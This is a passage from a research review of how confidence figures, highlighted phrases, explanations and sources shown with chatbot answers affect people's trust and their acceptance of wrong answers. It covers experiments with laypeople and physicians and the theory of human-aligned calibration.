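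The type of display mattered even less, accounting for under half a percent of the variation in any of the first ratings. Initial trust was highest for labels, followed by source icons, and lowest for percentages. Labels and source icons both scored about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations above percentages. But people who saw percentages did not differ significantly in trust from people who saw only the answer. The average for percentages combines people who saw 85% with people who saw 30%, so it doesn't show how far people trusted an answer marked 85%.

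Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, especially for health questions. The experiment had different participants, but the contrast with its results suggests that users' stated preferences are a poor predictor of how they will react to a display.

Participants trusted the medical answers least, about a quarter of a standard deviation less than the gardening answers. The effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics, so the evidence is weak for Warren and colleagues' suggestion that confidence displays had less effect on medical questions.

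Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Doctors rarely get feedback this quickly, so their initial level of trust may matter most.

Errors made with high confidence reduce trust more than errors made with low confidence. One interviewee, imagining a high-confidence error, said, "I would probably not use AI again." But high confidence had raised trust before the error, so part of the larger drop may be the loss of that gain. The size of the drop doesn't show whether people ended up trusting the high-confidence chatbot less than the low-confidence one.

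Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious figures may be preferable for this reason. Confident errors are common enough to matter. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and their overconfidence grew as questions got harder. Recalibrating the figures would help, but lowering them further would understate the models' accuracy, and users might then reject good answers.

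The experiment has serious limits as a guide to high-stakes use. Each person saw a single static screenshot and had no decision to make, so the ratings measure stated trust, not whether people would act on a dose. People who see confidence figures every day might learn to use them, or to ignore them. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, when they did the research.

### What people infer from the wording

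When a chatbot shows no figure, users have to judge its confidence from the way it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia for GPT-4o mini. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

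The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to participants. They call the difference in calibration error the calibration gap and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap.

| | Model's own confidence | People reading standard explanations | People reading wording matched to the model's confidence |
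|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People who read the models' standard explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, although the models' token probabilities distinguished them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging answers on it.

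People pick up some signal about whether an answer is correct from its wording alone. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants perceived correct answers as more confident than made-up ones, but an AUROC of about 0.6 suggests this signal is weak.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began by saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's estimates rose with each step for all three models, even though the researchers had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's real confidence.

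To estimate the effect of matching the phrase to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched 65% to 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher. Matching closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, as the last column of the table shows.

That estimate is optimistic because the researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, which closes a little over a third of the gap. Even so, three plain phrases conveyed a useful part of the information in the model's probabilities. The models are old, but the finding is mainly about how readers interpret the phrases, which has probably changed less.

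When the phrase matched the model's confidence, participants knew which answers to doubt, but they were no more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, because they had no better answer of their own. A doctor who learns that the cefepime dose is doubtful likewise needs a pharmacist or a reference book to find a better one.

An AI system's certainty can also influence how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Neither the presence nor the type of explanation made a detectable difference to this confidence.

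### How explanations change trust

A confidence figure usually appears beside an explanation, and the length of the explanation alone can affect trust. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short explanations (24 to 34 words) and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted short explanations more than bare statements, and long explanations most. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for bare statements.

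Tone can change how carefully people read without changing how much trust they report. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers planted errors in many of the explanations and used words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some, and "definitely" and "obvious" in others.

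Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their average trust was 2.56 out of 7 for hedged wording and 2.70 for both neutral and confident wording. These percentages seem to include explanations that had no planted error, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Moral judgements also differ from drug doses, which someone can look up. Still, the result suggests that studies measuring only stated trust could miss a display that makes people less careful without changing their trust ratings.

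Explanations can contain the model's reasoning or arguments for its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared several kinds of explanation, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that the participants mostly couldn't solve. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Participants accepted wrong answers at high rates, but comparison with a group that saw no explanation changes how to interpret those rates.

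| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The table does not fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people indiscriminately. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four percentage points. Arguments on both sides look most promising, because participants who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference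 of four or even seven points.

In 83.0% of cases, participants in the experiment said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so the argument couldn't show how the first model had reached its answer. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and only 55.8% of their judgements were correct.

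In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in different formats. Participants preferred reasoning that came with a plan or a list of sub-problems, but plain step-by-step reasoning was better for finding errors. With the formats they preferred, participants also tended to have high trust and little willingness to check.

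### Why marks raised trust in one experiment but not another

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people trusted an AI system more after seeing "factuality scores", which showed how closely each part of its answer matched a source text. The 208 participants, all IBM employees, saw a question, an answer with planted errors, and the source text, which they were told to treat as accurate. They rated their trust in the system on a seven-point scale, first without the scores and then with them. The scores appeared as colours on every part of the answer, colours on only the doubtful parts, or numbers, and applied either to whole phrases or to single terms.

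In the first experiment, about Beyoncé's films, average trust rose from 2.63 without marks to between 3.21 and 3.62 with them. In the second, which used a medical question and a workplace question, it rose from 2.75 to between 2.94 and 3.67. The increase was statistically significant for every design except numbers on single terms in the second experiment.

This seems to conflict only partly with Warren and colleagues' study, where participants trusted answers with percentages less than answers with labels or source icons, but not significantly more or less than unmarked answers. The remaining difference between the findings probably has several causes.

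The most important difference is probably that the IBM employees had the source in front of them and could see that the marks pointed to real errors. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants had one number for the whole answer, no source text to check the answer against, and no reason to think the number was accurate (it wasn't).

Another difference between the studies is that Do and colleagues asked how much people trusted the AI system that wrote the answer, while Warren and colleagues asked how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. A system that correctly flags its own errors may deserve more trust, even though the flagged answers deserve less. The doctor might be glad to have a chatbot that marks its cefepime dose as doubtful, and decide against using the dose because of that warning.

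The IBM employees also always saw the plain answer first, so they could compare the two versions and perhaps guess what the researchers hoped to find. Participants in the larger experiment saw only one version. Trust rose among the IBM employees, but it started low because the answer they saw was full of errors. Even with marks, their average trust stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

Do and colleagues also argue that the marks helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. Trust rose among participants who had at first judged the answer inaccurate, and fell among those who had judged it accurate. Useful marks should have this effect if the first group had noticed the errors and the second had missed them. But people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more average one next, whatever they see in between. The group whose trust fell was also small, with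 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second.

When Do and colleagues put confidence figures on whole phrases, trust rose in both experiments. Figures on single terms did worst in the second experiment, where participants also found the answer harder to check than with no marks (3.57 out of 7 for ease of checking, compared with 4.81). The researchers suspect there were too many marks. How a figure affects trust seems to depend on what it is attached to and whether the reader can test it.

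A doctor who sees only "90% confident" beside a dose is more like the people who saw a screenshot than like the IBM employees. Showing the relevant entry from a drug reference, and marking each part of the recommendation that differs from it, would give the doctor something to test. The marks would still depend on the reference being right for this patient, and higher trust in them would not show that the doctor had checked.

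## Whether showing a figure stops people from accepting wrong answers

People may rely on answers they don't trust, so trust ratings are a weaker test of a confidence figure than whether people who see it accept fewer wrong answers. Two experiments from 2026 came close to testing this. In one, members of the public did no better on medical questions when they could see how uncertain the model was. In the other, physicians reasoned better about patients' cases when a chatbot's recommendations came with its past accuracy, a rating and a warning light.

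### One figure, a diagram or highlighted words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether the US drug regulator has approved spironolactone for acne (it hasn't). Almost all the participants had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. Each question came with an answer and explanation that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and four of the answers were wrong. Before choosing yes or no, participants could open the sources linked below the answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

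Everyone saw the same answers, but each group of 48 saw a different display:

- the answer with no figure
- a red bar with one figure for the whole answer, such as "Uncertainty: 87%"
- a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own figure
- words shaded red according to how improbable the model had found them, with a slider to hide the fainter shading

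The figures on the bar and in the diagram came from the model's stated confidence, and the shading came from token probability.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed overall | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One figure | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
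| Figures on reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

These numbers are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and the raw percentages differ by up to five points. Participants in all four groups caught some errors, since someone who agreed with every answer would have been right half the time. They still accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the single figure did not reduce that share. Its small effects on agreement and accuracy were not statistically significant.

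The single figure did make participants less confident in their own answers, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That may be an improvement for people who were wrong more than a third of the time. But participants had to choose yes or no, so the experiment couldn't show whether their doubt would have led them to ask someone qualified.

Highlighting words raised participants' agreement with the answers by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Agreement rose about as much for right answers (5.9 points) as for wrong ones (5.6), so participants were no better at telling them apart. Some said the shading showed them where to look, while others found it distracting.

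The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. The estimated probability of clicking a link fell from 0.557 to 0.318, and that of searching the web from 0.342 to 0.247. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram instead of outside sources. One participant said they didn't check because the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The size of the drop is uncertain, because in a separate analysis in the paper the rate of link clicks with the diagram was only 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones.

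The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because Villavicencio and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of agreement, such as a fall from 67% to 51%. The displays also differed in where their figures came from and how they looked, so the results don't isolate the effect of finer detail.

### Marking phrases instead of words

Highlighting improbable words can mark correct ones, because a correct word is often improbable. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the year should be 1903. Shading by token probability can mark "physicist", which is right but hard to predict, and it gives words such as "was" a figure with no useful meaning. A single figure for the whole sentence combines its correct parts with the wrong year.

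Zhang and colleagues propose giving an uncertainty score to each phrase that makes a single claim. In their example, "Polish physicist" has a score of 0.08 and "1901" has 0.81. A cefepime recommendation could similarly have separate scores for the amount and the interval between doses, so the doctor would know which to look up.

A small program produces the marks by reading the main model's internal activity, finding the phrases and estimating the uncertainty of each. Its AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.944 on five models, far better than most results for whole answers. But the program learned from labels based on repeated sampling, which counted a phrase as uncertain if many of the main model's other answers didn't support it. It would therefore tend to miss errors that the main model repeats every time, as sampling agreement does.

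In the IBM experiments described earlier, marking phrases raised trust more consistently than marking single terms. These results don't show that readers reject more errors when phrases are marked.

### A trial in which physicians did better

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians to work through six written cases with or without a set of warnings. All had training in the use of AI. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, and the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six. (An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examined what flawed recommendations do to such physicians without any figure.)

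The treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, together with a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Reviewers scored the physicians' written reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

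The rating was the average confidence of three models from different families, listed in the trial's registration (under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva) as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, an average of 85% would be red if ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy was 90%, and orange if it was 80%. Green was probably rare, since all three models had to give a rating of 100%.

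The 7.6 points can't be credited to the rating alone, because the same physicians saw all the warnings. ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy may have made them more careful with every case, whatever the light showed. Separating the effects would require at least two more groups, one that saw only the benchmark accuracy and one that saw only the rating and light.

General caution also helped more in this trial than it usually would, because half of the recommendations contained errors. If only one in twenty had been wrong, the same caution would have led physicians to doubt many more good recommendations for each error they caught.

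Neither the trial's abstract nor its registration reports how often the light was red for the planted errors. If it was red for those three cases and orange for the others, physicians could tell from the light which recommendations were wrong. If it was red for all six, the light didn't help them tell which were wrong, and any benefit came from making them more careful in general.

The score also measures more than whether physicians accepted an error. According to the registration, it covers the quality of the alternative diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A warning could raise the score by prompting a physician to list more evidence against the recommendation, even if the final diagnosis stayed the same.

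### Signal, expertise and difficulty

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the physicians had a better signal. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that their figures may have failed to help because language models are often overconfident. But the single figures they displayed separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the right answers had 52%, 21% and 7%. These make 12 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Even if the fourth right answer had the highest uncertainty, the AUROC would be 0.69. Eight answers are too few to judge how good such figures are in general, but they are the ones participants saw.

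Participants could have done at least as well by following the figures mechanically. Someone who looked nothing up and reversed every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have got five of those seven questions right, or at least 62.5% of all eight. Participants, who could use the web, averaged 61.7%.

A poor signal therefore doesn't explain why the single figure failed, though it may explain why the highlighted words did. Participants couldn't tell that the figure was worth following. One wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". They also had nothing to compare it with, so they had to decide for themselves whether an uncertainty of 42% was high. The physicians could compare the rating with ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and the colour showed them the result. The word "uncertainty" may also have misled participants, since someone reading quickly could mistake an uncertainty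 of 87% for a good mark.

The signal in the physicians' trial may still have been better than physicians would get in practice. The researchers had planted the errors, and two of the three ratings came from models that had not written the recommendation. Kim and Kang's results showed that a model has more trouble catching its own mistakes.

Expertise could have made the warnings more effective, since a physician who sees a red light can go back to the symptoms and test results to look for a better answer. But it can't have produced the 7.6-point difference by itself, because both groups were physicians.

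Experts also accept a lot of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Explanations can make the problem worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

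The difficulty of the task is closely tied to expertise. Villavicencio and colleagues chose questions that most laypeople and popular search engines couldn't readily answer. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but was right only half the time. They conclude that prompting people to think critically isn't enough if people can't understand what they find.

The physicians also had more time, about 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes per case. The public's session averaged 23.8 minutes for eight questions and the questionnaires, which left at most three minutes per question. People with so little time may notice a warning but not have time to act on it.

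Neither experiment varied expertise, difficulty or time, so comparing them can't show which matters most. An experiment could separate some of these causes by giving physicians and laypeople the same cases and warnings, with short and long time limits.

### Sources and contradictions as cues

A confidence figure can lead people to doubt an answer but doesn't help them find a better one, while a source can do both. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations and sources, the two parts of an answer that people most often use to judge it.

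Researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. These participants looked for sources to verify details and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. In the main experiment, 308 people answered hard questions using prepared responses attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

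Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. A confidence figure should have the same effect as sources, but it didn't in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

Contradictions in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, compared with both consistent explanations and no explanation. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that arose naturally in the models' text, so the contradictory answers may have been less convincing in other ways, which could explain part of the effect.

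Two of the wrong answers in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues contained clues of this kind. One called Benadryl an antihistamine and the nasal spray Rhinocort a corticosteroid, then concluded that Benadryl did not contain more antihistamine than Rhinocort. The other said the US regulator had approved spironolactone for acne, but its sources included "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label use means prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator hasn't approved. A participant who knew the term could have caught the error without opening a link.

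Contradictions can help users notice a wrong answer, but a wrong answer can also be consistent. For example, a chatbot that recommends the standard cefepime dose for a patient with no kidney function can explain the dose coherently, because everything it writes would be true of a patient with healthy kidneys.

Sources help only if they exist, support the claim and get read. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI search tools gave inaccurate sources, and an experiment in which participants rarely clicked on links. In the US court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up, and the judge sanctioned the lawyers. Trying to open the decisions would have shown that they didn't exist.

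Even detailed, accurate marks showing which claims the sources support may not change what people do with an answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks an answer into claims and matches each to evidence in a set of scientific papers. It marks unsupported claims and points out relevant claims that the answer leaves out. The researchers asked 26 domain experts from a research organisation to edit AI-written text, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations.

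The experts trusted the model less with the detailed marks, but they didn't change significantly more characters when editing its text. With 26 people, the study could have missed a small difference, and the character count includes edits that improve style without correcting errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the result partly to limited time and the effort of rewriting. They also cite a laboratory study in which highlighting helped people catch errors.

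### What users question in real conversations

People may be more careful in experiments than they would be at home, because researchers ask them to judge answers and put a search box beside each one. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what users wrote after receiving an answer in ordinary conversations. They used two public collections containing 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

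Users questioned 28.7% of those answers, either by asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", or by disputing the answer, sometimes with a correction. They continued without questioning the rest. The records don't show clicks or web searches, so some users may have checked elsewhere before continuing. The true rate of checking is therefore probably higher, but it can't be estimated from these records.

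Users questioned an average of 28.7% of answers, but a few conversations accounted for much of the questioning, which means that many users questioned almost nothing. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the top tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

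Expressions of uncertainty made little difference. When an answer contained one, users were 1.10 times as likely to ask for evidence, and 1.04 times as likely to dispute the answer, rather than continue. If 10% of users would normally ask for evidence, this would raise the share to about 11%. The ratios were somewhat larger for answers that suggested checking, at 1.23 for asking and 1.24 for disputing.

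These are associations, and chatbots probably express uncertainty more often on difficult questions, where users might question the answer anyway. The wording may therefore have had even less effect than the ratios suggest. Biswas and Lin also used a language model to label the users' replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the sampled labels for asking and disputing, but the researchers did not measure how many such replies the model missed.

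The conversations also show why sources may help less in practice than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. An answer that mentions "studies" may seem well supported but give the user nothing to read. About 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The method for detecting these references was often wrong, but after a correction for false detections, they were still about 16 times as common as web addresses. Some links may also be missing from the saved records.

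Biswas and Lin therefore recommend measuring claims of authority separately from sources that a user can open. Otherwise, a developer could raise a chatbot's transparency score by having it mention experts more often.

### Whether people treat unmarked text as checked

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer could make people less careful with the rest. If a chatbot marks the dosing interval in a cefepime recommendation but not the dose, the doctor may assume the dose has been checked, when the system may just have failed to detect an error in it. The doctor would then look up the interval but give the wrong dose, with more confidence than if the chatbot had marked nothing.

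Whether this makes a display harmful depends on how many errors it marks and how much checking it discourages. Let $f$ be the share of errors that the display marks, $c$ the share of all text that a reader would check without marks, and $c'$ the share of unmarked text that the reader still checks with them. Assume that the reader checks everything marked, chooses the rest at random and always recognises an error when checking it. The display then helps the reader catch more errors if

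$$f + (1-f)\,c' > c$$

In the earlier example of 100 answers, 20 had confidence figures of 60%, and 10 of the 22 errors were among them. If a display marks only those 20, $f$ is about 0.45. A reader who would otherwise check 30 answers at random would find 6.6 errors on average, but can find 10 by checking only the 20 marked answers.

A more careful reader could catch fewer errors with the same display. Someone who would check 60 of the 100 answers without marks would find about 13 errors. To find as many with marks, this reader must check the 20 marked answers and about 27% of the 80 unmarked ones. A reader who assumes the unmarked answers are safe, and so skips them, finds only 10 errors. The display can therefore harm people who check a lot, who may include many professionals, even though it helps people who check little.

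In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, link clicks fell from 55.7% to 31.8% with the diagram. If every click were a full check, a display that reduced checking by that much would have to mark roughly 35% of the errors for users to catch as many as they would without it. But participants often checked an answer and still got it wrong, so the loss from less checking would be smaller. This trade-off is another reason the number of planted errors that turned the light red matters in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

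The errors left unmarked are also likely to include those that the model makes consistently, which give the reader little other reason for doubt.

Some evidence suggests that people treat unmarked text as checked. Highlighting words increased agreement with both wrong and right answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that such cues provide "local reassurance" that makes people accept more answers overall. The unshaded words may have reassured participants, but the experiment didn't test this. The interviewee who assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer made a similar inference from a single figure.

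But if participants had assumed that the unmarked words had been checked, they should also have looked up less. Highlighting words did not significantly reduce link clicks or searches. The diagram did, although it had a figure for every step and so left nothing unmarked. Participants may have agreed more with the highlighted answers for another reason, such as the impression that the system was sophisticated.

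People also accept a lot of text when there are no marks, and marks can't discourage people from checking if they weren't going to check anyway. Participants who saw no figure accepted about half of the wrong answers, and users in real conversations openly questioned fewer than a third of the answers they could have checked.

A direct test would show two groups the same wrong, unmarked sentence in an answer. The first group would see marks on other sentences in the answer, and the second would see no marks. If the first group accepted the wrong sentence more often or looked it up less, the marks elsewhere would be the cause. Repeating the test with a note that unmarked text has not been verified would show whether a plain warning is enough to prevent the mistake.

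## When a calibrated figure conflicts with the user's own judgement

A doctor who sees "90% confident" beside the cefepime dose usually already has an opinion about the dose, which affects what the doctor does next. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were surer of their own answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one from an AI system, with 42% lower odds for each extra point on the confidence scale. After seeing the system's answers, participants were right 49.8% of the time, although the researchers had told them it had been right about 76% of the time.

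Overruling the system is sensible only if the answers the user doubts are the incorrect ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee that users will decide well when they combine the figure with their own doubts.

### How a calibrated figure can mislead

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, half marked 80% and half marked 60%. Before looking at the mark, a clinician reads each answer and feels either sure or doubtful that it is right.

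| Mark | Clinician | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Sure | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 60% | Sure | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Both marks are perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 100 answers marked 80% are right, as are 60 of the 100 marked 60%. The clinician's judgement is also informative, since 77% of the answers the clinician is sure of are right, compared with 61% of the doubtful ones. But among the doubtful answers, 70% of those with the lower mark are right, compared with 50% of those with the higher mark. A clinician who lets a high mark overcome doubt will therefore accept the less accurate ones.

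A calibrated figure can conflict with a clinician's judgement when the clinician has information the model lacks. The clinician may doubt an answer marked 80% because the patient is on dialysis, which the prompt didn't mention. An answer marked 60% may look doubtful only because the dose is unusual. The unusual dose could also lower the model's confidence, even if it is right for this patient.

To see how much the pattern lowers a user's score, suppose the user gains one point for accepting a right answer, loses two for accepting a wrong one, and gets zero for rejecting an answer.

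| Answers the clinician accepts | Points |
|---|---|
| All 200 | 20 |
| Those the clinician is sure of | 35 |
| Those marked 80% | 40 |
| Those marked 80% that the clinician is sure of | 60 |
| The same, plus doubtful answers marked 60% | 65 |

The best rule is for the clinician, when in doubt, to accept answers marked 60% and reject answers marked 80%. This is a strange rule, and clinicians would be unlikely to think of it without records like the ones in the first table.

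### The alignment condition

Some earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with uncalibrated figures than with calibrated ones. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tries to explain why. It proposes a condition, called human-alignment, on how the figure relates to the user's confidence.

Let $h$ be the user's own confidence that an answer is right, before seeing the figure, and let $b$ be the figure. Perfect alignment means that whenever $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$,

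$$P(\text{right} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{right} \mid h', b')$$

If the user's confidence and the figure are both at least as high for one group of answers as for another, the first group must be at least as likely to be right. The example breaks this condition twice. Among answers the clinician doubts, 70% are right when the figure is 60%, but only 50% are right when it is 80%. Among answers with a figure of 60%, 70% are right when the clinician is doubtful, but only 50% are right when the clinician is sure.

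Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational user trusts an answer more when either the model's stated confidence or the user's own confidence is higher. Someone who accepts an answer at 70% would also accept it at 80%, other things being equal. They prove that in infinitely many situations, every rule for accepting answers that fits this assumption performs worse than the best possible rule, even though the stated figure is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is informative. The proof does not establish how common these situations are.

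Under perfect alignment, by contrast, at least one rule that trusts higher figures more is as good as any rule based on the two confidences. If alignment is slightly off, the theorem limits the loss, but the limit can be very loose. In the example, it allows a loss of up to 0.8 points per answer, while the best such rule loses only 0.025 (60 points instead of 65 over 200 answers).

Alignment alone doesn't make a figure useful. Giving every answer the same figure would meet the alignment condition as long as the clinician was right more often when sure, so figures also need to distinguish well between right and wrong answers.

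Combining the two opinions by formula doesn't avoid the problem either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and a model that both give calibrated probabilities. They prove that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two alone, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The result still allows for one of them to correct only the other's obvious errors.

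### Calibrating within groups of user confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a developer can meet the alignment condition by calibrating the figure separately for each level of user confidence. For example, answers marked 70% would be right 70% of the time both among those the clinician doubts and among those the clinician is sure of. If the same holds for every other mark, an answer with a higher mark is always more likely to be right, however confident the clinician is.

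In the example, the correction would change a mark of 80% to 100% when the clinician is sure and 50% when the clinician is doubtful. It would change a mark of 60% to 50% when the clinician is sure and 70% when the clinician is doubtful. Accepting every answer with a corrected mark above two thirds would then earn the full 65 points.

The new figures already include the clinician's opinion, so the clinician may count it twice. A clinician who sees 70% but still rejects the answer out of doubt would lose the benefit of the correction. The system would therefore have to make clear that the figure already accounts for that doubt.

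The correction also takes more data, because each level of user confidence needs its own set of graded answers. A hospital that needs hundreds of graded answers per specialty to check a single figure would need several times as many.

### Testing alignment with a card game

The 2023 paper tested the theory on 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people, who judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and strangers' incomes. People raised their confidence more when the advice came with a higher figure, as the theory assumes. The link between alignment and good decisions was less clear. Alignment was worst on the income task, yet people with advice did almost as well as the advice alone (an AUROC of 79.9% against 80.0%). On the painting task, where alignment was much better, they fell further short (82.0% against 86.7%).

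The same researchers ran an experiment because comparing different tasks can't isolate the effect of alignment. In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025), participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They stated their confidence that it was red, saw an "AI" confidence figure for red, and could then change their guess. Each played 24 rounds, with a bonus of 12 pence per point. Of the 703 people recruited, 401 were in the four groups compared and 302 supplied data for recalibration.

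The experiment didn't use a language model. The researchers set the figure from the make-up of the pile so that it would be calibrated, and varied alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, participants tended to see extra black cards when the pile had more red than the figure suggested, so they felt less sure of red when red was more likely. In the table, the largest alignment error is the biggest drop in the chance of red when neither the figure nor the participant's own confidence falls.

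| Cards shown | Figure | Largest alignment error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased sample | Original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated the pile's difference from the figure | Original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Hid the pile's difference from the figure | Original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
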